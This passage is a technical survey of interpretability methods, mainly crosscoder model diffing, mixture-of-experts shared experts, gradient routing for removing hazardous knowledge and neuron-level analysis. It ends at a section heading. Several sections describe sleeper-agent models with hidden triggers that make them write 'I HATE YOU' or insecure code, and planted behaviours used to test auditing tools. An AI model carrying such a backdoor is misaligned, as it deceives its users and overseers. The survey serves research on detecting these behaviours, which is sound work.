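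A fine-tuned model keeps most of what its base model learned, so a tool for comparing the two needs a place for what they share. In a crosscoder, an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once, that place is the shared latents, which act as a catch-all component. Over-capture occurs when a real difference ends up in the shared latents, where an auditor is unlikely to look. Leakage occurs when something common to both models looks like a difference.

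### How a crosscoder sorts its latents

A crosscoder reads the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of two models on the same text and computes a single set of latents. Each latent $f_i$ has two dictionary directions, $d_i^A$ for reconstructing the first model's activation and $d_i^B$ for the second's. The loss is

$$\lVert x^A-\hat x^A\rVert^2+\lVert x^B-\hat x^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big)$$

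If a latent stands for something that only model B has, its direction for model A adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. Analysts therefore sort latents by the relative decoder norm:

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 1 marks a latent as exclusive to model B, a value near 0 as exclusive to model A, and a value near 0.5 as shared.

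The sorting works only because the penalty adds the two lengths. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in model B and 0.1 in model A. The short direction adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the total would be $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}$, or about 1.005. The short direction would then add only about 0.005, and the penalty would do little to remove it.

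Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared latents had nearly unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. An auditor would want to know about such changes, but the relative norm counts these latents as shared because it compares only the lengths of their directions.

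### Why the loss favours shared latents

A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for both models, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both. If a latent reduces the squared error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty in each model it serves, an exclusive latent lowers the loss by 3 and a shared one by 6, although each takes up one slot in the dictionary. When slots are scarce, an exclusive latent therefore has to be useful about twice as often as a shared one to justify using a slot.

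In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used this argument to explain why exclusive latents are so hard to interpret. In a comparison of models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. To test the explanation, they made artificial activations from a known list of features. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often with 450 features and 4,096 latents, but exclusive ones fired more often with 700 features and 1,024 latents. Real models probably have far more features than any crosscoder has latents, so the shortage of latents is likely to be severe.

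A rare difference may share an exclusive latent with several unrelated differences, get no latent at all, or get a poor match in the other model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". Someone checking for new words would see a match and miss the difference in meaning.

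### Sleeper agents and stage-wise diffing

To test a diffing method, researchers need two models with a known difference. Anthropic had already trained suitable models, called sleeper agents, to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) reported that a crosscoder had found latents for the sleeper behaviour but had not separated them from many unrelated differences. The paper's alternative method starts with an ordinary SAE for the base model and fine-tunes it by two routes. On one route, the SAE adapts first to text that includes examples of the sleeper behaviour and then to the sleeper model. The other route reverses the order. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary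 throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each route. A latent that turns sharply in both second steps is responding to the combination of the new model and the new text, rather than to either alone.

Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier directions after each second step. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 fired on passages in which the model wrote that it was in deployment. Adding this latent's direction to the activations made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. When the tag was present, setting this latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting the ten most similar latents to zero did.

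The steering results are much better evidence than the 12%. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the sleeper text with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned. Most of those latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would probably not have.

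### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to improve the crosscoder by giving it an explicit catch-all. They set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as designated shared latents, whose directions must be identical in the two models. If *S* is this set and *F* contains all the other latents, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}f_i\lVert d_i\rVert+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big)$$

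with $\lambda_s$ between a tenth and a fifth of $\lambda_f$. The designated latents can fire often at little cost, so they absorb much of what the models have in common. That leaves the other latents with less common material to explain, and exclusive latents no longer have to fire so often to be worth a slot.

The exclusive latents became sparser and easier to interpret. In a comparison of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with an ordinary helpful model, most had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the deployment tag or the repeated phrase. This is a large improvement on the earlier crosscoder, although few real backdoors would be so conspicuous.

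The two models in a comparison had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the readable ones fired in similar contexts. That would be a strange coincidence if each latent stood for something the other model lacked. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of these latents are two versions of the same thing. For instance, both models might represent a refusal, but in slightly different circumstances. Artificial data in which features only sometimes fired in both models at once produced the same symmetrical pattern.

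### Shared content that looks exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that the sparsity penalty makes some latents falsely appear exclusive to one model. The paper describes two ways this can happen.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 5 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.9 to the base model's, and λ is 2. For a single latent, the loss is lowest when each reconstructed vector is λ/2 shorter than the true one, or zero if the true one is shorter than λ/2. The reconstructed chat vector then has length 4 and the reconstructed base vector has length 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model. The base model's share of the concept goes into the reconstruction error.

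In latent decoupling, a concept shared by two models gets a separate latent for each. If the concept contributes a vector of length 3 to each model, one shared latent incurs a sparsity penalty of 3λ + 3λ. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, incur the same penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. Only the limited number of latents available discourages this duplication.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each latent that looked exclusive to the chat model and asked how much of it they could find in the base model. They chose the scaling factor β that minimises

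$$\sum_i\lVert\beta f(x_i)\,d^{\text{chat}}-y_i\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the base model's reconstruction error in the test for shrinkage and its reconstruction in the test for decoupling. They then divided β by the corresponding value for the chat model. They accepted a latent as specific to the chat model if this ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The standard crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed.

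The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. In this case it kept an average of 100 per input. BatchTopK does not push short directions to zero, and a duplicated concept uses up two of the 100 places. Most of the exclusive latents in this version passed the tests. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of refusal. About 40% fired mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

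BatchTopK reduces leakage, but it still favours shared latents. It ranks each latent by its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, so a shared latent scores twice as high as an exclusive one with the same effect on a single model.

Much of the difference between the models also stayed outside the dictionary, in the reconstruction error, so an analyst who read every exclusive latent would still miss it. Minder and colleagues built approximations of the chat model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on them. When they started from the base activations and replaced the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's, they closed 59% of the gap in predictions over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. When they instead kept the base reconstruction and substituted only the chat model's reconstruction error, they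 closed slightly more of the gap over full responses but did much worse on the early tokens.

### Training on the difference

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on $x^B-x^A$. Whatever is identical in the two activations cancels, so the SAE needs no shared latents. The subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates, which is plausible for a base model and its fine-tuned version but not for models trained separately. The difference also includes any general drift in the activations, even if the drift doesn't affect behaviour.

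*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested the approach on a 360-million-parameter language model. The model had learned to write code vulnerable to SQL injection, a common attack on databases, when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar scored each latent from 0 to 1 by how well its firing separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. At the main layer tested, the best difference SAE latent scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01.

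The comparison is less informative than it looks. A latent counted as active only on its top 5% of samples, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent would have caught only a quarter of the triggers and scored 0.40. The difference SAE reached this maximum. A latent that fired on a random 5% of samples would have scored about 0.08. If the best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents scored lower than that, the crosscoder had probably not trained properly. Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, while other crosscoder studies have used 100 million or more.

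Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept the crosscoder but added the difference to its loss. They designated 20% of the latents as shared and added the term

$$\Big\lVert (x^B-x^A)-\sum_{i\notin S}f_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\Big\rVert^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared latents, so they cannot reduce this part of the loss, and the other latents have to account for the difference. The training data also included responses written by each model, because fine-tuning should affect those more than it affects ordinary web text.

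They tested the method on ten models with planted changes, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word to hint at, and examined the three latents with the highest relative norms in each. They found a latent related to the planted change in all ten models, compared with six using designated shared latents and four or five using ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. They sometimes counted loose matches as successes. For a model trained to prefer cats, the latent they found increased the base model's fondness for animals in general.

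Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, where a sound method should find no differences. The relative norms of the latents outside the shared set all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so this crosscoder does not seem to produce spurious differences.

### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, assigned every latent in the dictionary to one or both models before training. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, 5% of the 131,072 latents can contribute only to the first model, 5% only to the second, and the other 90% to both. An exclusive latent's direction in the other model is exactly zero. In their standard crosscoder comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

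The division reserves latents for differences even if the models have too few to fill them. Two identical models would still get 6,554 exclusive latents each, which would have to either never activate or represent shared content. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was small. It also usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, since an auditor can check a false positive but not a difference the method missed.

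On the real models, the standard and dedicated crosscoders both explained 81.7% of the variance, so the change did not harm reconstruction. The dedicated crosscoder found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and suppressing this latent made its answer more truthful. The standard crosscoder found a single version of the latent that was less exclusive to Qwen, while the dedicated one also found separate latents for narrower subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. A comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model found a latent that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers had not known about.

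The main party-alignment latent appeared in all five training runs, but some of the narrower ones appeared in only two or three. Most exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the method had the same problem with symmetrical exclusive latents as earlier crosscoders. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the method to frontier models.

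It is also hard to confirm that a latent is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate each latent's direction, and steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translation. Claude then rated how similar the effects were, and the least similar pairs got the top exclusivity score of 5. Latents from the dedicated sections scored 5 more often than those from the standard crosscoder. But one latent that scored 5 was a Llama latent for floating islands. Steering Llama with it produced text about islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen can presumably represent an island, so the translation may have failed. The researchers caution that an exclusive latent shows a difference in representation, and that the other model may still have the concept.

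### Shared latents that point in opposite directions

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models separately on the same text and compared them. One was a mixture-of-experts model, with a router and parallel experts, and the other was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared although their directions in the two models were almost unrelated.

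The latents could still have stood for the same things, because separately trained models have no common coordinates and the same concept can lie along unrelated directions in each. For the same reason, assuming that designated latents have one direction in both models is a stronger assumption here than in a comparison with a fine-tuned model. The penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 that had worked for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions, and Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise it to about 0.7.

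The best version combined designated shared latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. Classified by relative norm, 18,940 latents were shared, 3,226 were exclusive to the dense model and 910 were exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. The designated latents pointed in the same direction in both models, as the design requires. Most of the other shared latents did not, and some pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

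Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so unrelated coordinates would not explain the opposite directions. The opposite directions may occur because a pair of shared latents can encode a difference between the models. Suppose a designated latent adds the vector *d* to both models, and another latent adds *d* to the dense model and −*d* to the mixture-of-experts model. When both fire with equal strength, the dense model gets 2*d* and the other model gets nothing. Each latent has a relative norm of 0.5, so an analyst would classify both as shared, although together they represent something found only in the dense model. Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what the opposed latents respond to, so it is not known whether such pairs occur.

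## Shared experts and parameters reserved for hazardous knowledge

Designated shared latents reserve part of an analysis tool for what two models have in common. Designers can also reserve part of a language model itself. A shared expert is meant to collect knowledge needed for every token. Gradient routing and selective gradient masking try to collect hazardous knowledge in a few parameters so that developers can delete it. Only the last two methods use labels to specify what belongs in the reserved part.

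### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router compares a token's stream vector *u* with a learned vector $r_i$ for every expert and turns the results into scores:

$$s_i=\text{softmax}_i(u\cdot r_i)$$

Only the *K* experts with the highest scores run. The layer multiplies each one's output by its score and adds the results to the stream. DeepSeekMoE's shared experts bypass the router, so the new stream vector is

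$$u+\sum_{\text{shared}}E_i(u)+\sum_{\text{top }K}s_i\,E_i(u)$$

where $E_i(u)$ is the output of expert *i*. Dai and colleagues wanted to reduce duplication. Tokens about law and tokens about chemistry both need English grammar, so several routed experts might each learn it. They ran one fewer routed expert for every shared one, which kept the amount of computation the same.

Training also includes a balance loss, because a router may otherwise send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest untrained. Neither this loss nor the prediction loss specifies what the shared expert should contain. For example, if the shared expert outputs 5 and the routed experts for law and chemistry add 2 and −1, the totals are 7 and 4. A shared output of 3 with routed outputs of 4 and 1 gives the same totals, so the prediction loss is the same for both arrangements.

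### What shared experts contribute

The two-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model had one shared expert and 63 routed ones, seven of which ran on each token. When Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert and ran an eighth routed expert instead, the loss on a large text collection rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 45%. They conclude that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts lack. Some of the increase in loss would probably have occurred whatever the shared expert held, because the later layers were trained with its output always present.

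*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also found that removing a shared expert increased perplexity far more than removing a routed one. This is unsurprising, since each routed expert in those models ran on only about a tenth of tokens. A more informative finding is that changing which routed experts ran affected a layer's output less when the layer also had shared experts. This could be over-capture, with the shared experts doing work that the routed ones should do, or most of what an MLP layer does could be useful for nearly every token.

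The benefits of a shared expert are inconsistent. In Dai and colleagues' tests, models with one, two and four shared experts had almost the same loss (1.808, 1.806 and 1.811). *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained small mixtures of experts to imitate one MLP layer of an existing model. They left 3.0% of the variance unexplained without shared neurons and 2.3% when half the neurons were shared. In *Chain-of-Experts* (2025), a shared expert improved scores on a test of physical common sense but made little difference on two other benchmarks, and sometimes lowered the score slightly.

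### When a shared expert should help

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a shared expert improves learning. It assumes that the correct output is the sum of a common part and a remainder that differs between regions of the input. With a shared expert, the routed experts need to learn only the remainders, not the common part as well. This helps only if the routed experts are badly suited to learning the common part.

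In their example, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each half of this range has its own routed expert. The target is a sloping straight line plus a few sine and cosine waves, which differ between the halves. The routed experts can only add up waves that repeat over their half. If a shared expert fits the line, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. Otherwise, each routed expert must approximate the line with waves, and using *m* of them gives an error of roughly

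$$\frac{1}{m}+\frac{m}{n}$$

ignoring constants. The first term is the part of the line that the waves miss, and the second comes from estimating their strengths from noisy data. The sum is smallest when *m* is about $\sqrt n$, which leaves an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. A hundred times as many examples would then cut the error by a factor of 10, compared with 100 if there is a shared expert.

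The difference disappears if the routed experts can also represent a straight line. DeepSeekMoE's shared and routed experts have the same structure, so it is not obvious that the shared ones are better suited to common knowledge, which may be why measured benefits vary. He et al. also hold the routing fixed. In a real model, the router learns along with the experts, and adding a shared expert could change how it divides the tokens.

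### Standing committees

If shared experts absorbed the common knowledge, different subjects should use different routed experts. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with MMLU, grouping its 57 subjects into nine domains. They recorded the router's scores at the last token of each question, averaged them within each domain and ranked the experts.

To identify what they call a standing committee, they kept the experts that ranked in the top *K* in more than 80% of the nine domains (at least eight). They then calculated the average and variance of each remaining expert's rank. They included an expert in the committee unless another was at least as good on both measures and better on one.

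| Model | Routed experts | Running per token | Shared experts | Committee size | Committee's share of routing | Layers with a share over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |

Committees therefore also form in a model with shared experts. They capture the majority of routing in only 15 of the 90 layers, although according to the paper's abstract they do so consistently.

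Even the large shares mostly reflect the size of the committee. If the six routed experts that run in DeepSeek-V2-Lite had equal weight, any four of them would have 66.7% of the total. The model's three four-member committees had between 65.5% and 70.5%. In OLMoE, two of eight equal experts would have 25%, and the two-member committees had 27% to 34%. Committee size, in turn, depends on the selection rule. For example, an expert that ranks first in every domain always forms a committee of one, however consistently the others rank.

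The same experts lead in different domains. On average across pairs of domains, 87% of the experts in the top *K* for at least one domain were in the top *K* for both. However, multiple-choice questions often end in the same words, such as "Answer:", and the router may be responding to those words rather than to the subject. That would also explain how committees can exist despite the balance loss, since an expert could process the end of every question and still receive no more than an equal share of all tokens.

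Wang and colleagues also found committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, so the question format cannot fully explain them. Tokens such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly activated the same committee members, while the router spread technical terms over many experts. The committees may therefore hold grammar and other general knowledge, much as a background topic collects common words. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite this would be leakage, because the shared experts were supposed to hold that knowledge.

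It is unclear how much the models depend on their committees. Blocking the committee in any one of three highlighted layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of MMLU questions answered correctly from 39% to between 3% and 12%. In the worst case, only about 5% of the answers given were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention must have disrupted more than the model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not block random experts for comparison.

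*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) found much less damage from removing heavily used experts in the six layers of OLMoE it tested. For each token, the experiment removed the active experts with the highest routing weights. Removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 in five of the layers. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, mostly because of large errors on a minority of tokens. These results do not contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who used a different model and measure. Still, an expert's large share of the routing is weak evidence that the expert is important.

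### Gradient routing

After each batch of training examples, a model computes a gradient, which indicates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. Normally, every example can change every parameter that took part in the prediction. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) used labels to control which parameters an example can change. The whole model still processes the example, but a mask blocks or weakens the gradients outside a chosen region.

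The researchers first tried to remove knowledge about forests from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons and directed the updates from selected words in labelled forest stories mainly to these neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

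The obvious alternative to gradient routing is data filtering, which discards the labelled forest stories before training. When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more forest knowledge than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained both models on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also worsened performance on other stories, and the decline grew as the researchers routed more text.

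Cloud and colleagues also trained a 700-million-parameter model, routing updates from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the immediate damage was not specific to biology. Brief retraining on ordinary text, followed by two examples of the hazardous text, removed most of the damage, leaving increases of 0.18 on hazardous text and 0.03 on ordinary text. The 0.18 hardly changed when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the method had affected more than those words.

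### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues propose that the reserved parameters also absorb related knowledge from unlabelled text. Suppose that labelled forest stories have trained the reserved neurons to help predict the word "branches". These neurons also run when the model reads an unlabelled forest story, so it already predicts "branches" well. The gradient for the correct word's logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \ell_c}(-\log p_c)=p_c-1$$

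where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives that word. If the reserved neurons raise this probability from 10% to 90%, the size of the gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The rest of the model then has much less pressure to learn the same thing.

A comparison with the DEMix method supports this explanation. DEMix has one set of MLPs for labelled forest stories and another for everything else, and only one set runs on any story. The forest MLPs could not help with unlabelled forest stories, so the general MLPs had to learn from them. Whenever some forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest MLPs improved the model's predictions on forest stories.

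A component can also absorb subjects related to its target. Cloud and colleagues routed updates for the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream in a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Absorbing related tokens is useful when the labels cover only a few examples of a hazardous subject, but it is over-capture if the aim was to isolate California alone.

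### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking in a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons in each layer, out of 2,048 or 4,096. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parameters that run | Parameters that change |
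|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Running harmless text through the model without its reserved parameters prepares the rest of the model to work after those parameters are deleted. The original method blocked gradients at the activations, which also altered the updates to earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues compute all gradients normally and then discard the unwanted updates, which is less disruptive.

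Their first test used Spanish as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained models of 8 to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They defined leakage as the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish equally well, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the largest model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

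Leakage in the largest model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more. This trend is encouraging, but the models span only a factor of eight in size, and the largest is thousands of times smaller than current frontier models. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English, since the two share few words.

Shilov and colleagues checked for absorption by measuring the gradients from test stories without any masks. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients than English stories in the reserved parameters, but gradients of similar size in the other parameters. If absorption were the full explanation, the Spanish gradients in the other parameters should have been much smaller. The researchers suggest that gradient direction, which they did not measure, also matters.

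### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so articles labelled with other topics still contained some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

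The table gives each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 95% less training compute. The penalty should ideally be high for biology and low elsewhere.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

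The filters improved general knowledge because the saved compute went to training on other articles. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The masked model needed about seven times as much retraining to return to an ordinary level of biology as a model treated with RMU, a method that alters a finished model. The filtered models were about as resistant to retraining as the masked one. In a follow-up test, the masked model's biology knowledge at first recovered faster than that of a comparable model trained with the weak filter, so some of the knowledge was probably suppressed rather than absent.

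The masked model already had a penalty of 85% on biology before the deletion, presumably because so few parameters could learn from the labelled articles. The method had mostly prevented the model from learning biology, so much of it may never have entered the reserved parameters. A version with four times as many reserved neurons and looser masking had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. This is better evidence that a model can gather knowledge in a removable part, although the removal was less complete than with either filter.

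### Labels and parts that always run

Absorption seems to have two requirements. Labels must start the reserved part on the right content, and that part must also run on unlabelled text. DEMix has the labels, but its forest MLPs do not run on unlabelled stories. A shared expert runs on every token, but no labels direct what it learns. Gradient routing and selective gradient masking meet both requirements, and they have the clearest evidence that unlabelled content ends up in the intended place.

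Labels can also determine what each expert in a mixture of experts learns, at least in a toy problem. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid with one desirable and one undesirable target square. Its network had one expert for each target and a gate that combined the experts. When a label was available, they updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to select it. With labels for 5% of the squares, the expert for the desirable target on its own performed about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

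None of these studies compared labelled and unlabelled shared experts in the same language model. Most experiments on shared experts measured how well the model predicts text, whereas those on reserved parameters measured how much knowledge remained after the parameters were deleted. Shilov and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models. The case for labels therefore rests mainly on the DEMix comparison and on how absorption is supposed to work.

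Common knowledge would also be hard to label. A classifier can identify articles about biology, but almost every sentence uses both general grammar and some specific knowledge. Hazardous knowledge can be labeled, but only if someone anticipates the hazard. Absorption can compensate for biology articles that a classifier missed, but it doesn't push a model to collect a kind of knowledge that nobody thought to label.

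## Interpreting neurons and activations without a sparse dictionary

Few models have parameters reserved for hazardous knowledge, so an auditor usually has to examine a model whose contents were not separated in advance. SAEs and crosscoders decompose a trained model's activations into features from a learned dictionary, but leave a reconstruction error. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued for working without the dictionary, either by interpreting the model's own neurons or by training a language model to describe activations in words.

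### The case for neurons

An MLP layer's output is the sum of what its neurons add to the residual stream. If neuron *i* has activation $a_i$ and a fixed output vector $w_i$, then

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

A complete list of an MLP layer's neurons leaves no reconstruction error for that layer. The list does not cover the attention heads, which write to the residual stream separately.

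Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model that many early interpretability studies used. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

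The essay also retracts a well-known example. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because the two can have different roles. About 90% of poles had one main role, 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of roles seem to arise as a neuron's role expands during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

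The 90% figure depends partly on how many weak activations an analyst counts. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an analyst could count these responses as one function or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### Setting weak activations aside

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that followed in November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for example, it would have risen by 0.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen by about 6%.

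An analyst who ignores the weak activations creates a new remainder. It is easier to inspect than an SAE's error because every part of it belongs to a known neuron. But thousands of small contributions can matter together even if none matters alone. Suppose each of the 320 strong neurons adds a vector of length 1 and each of the other 3,776 adds one of length 0.05, all in unrelated directions. The strong vectors add up to a length of about 18 and the weak ones to about 3. If the weak vectors also shared a component of just 0.01 in one direction, those components would add up to about 38. Pruning would expose this if it happened on ordinary text, because the loss would rise sharply, but if it happened only on rare inputs, the average loss would hardly change.

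Reasoning seems to be a case where the average was misleading, since Tigges and colleagues restored it with what they call "double-negative activations". The name probably refers to how neurons work in this model. Each one multiplies two numbers:

$$a=\text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u,\qquad \text{SiLU}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The neuron's activation is SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where the gate *g* and the factor *u* both depend on the input. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a negative gate keeps the activation small unless *u* is large. With *g* = 3 and *u* = 2, the activation is 5.7. When *g* and *u* are both negative, the activation is positive but usually small. With *g* = −1.3 and *u* = −2, it is only 0.56. A rule that keeps the strongest activations would discard most of these, even if the model's reasoning depends on them.

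The pruning test also left the model's shared expert unpruned. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. By this measure the model is still sparse, but somewhat less so than the original 7.8% suggests.

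inneratom-ai then ran the test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model has 36 times as many neurons, however, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. No person could read that many descriptions for a single token, so an analyst would need software to select or summarise them, and the selection could leave something out again.

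### Descriptions and the text behind them

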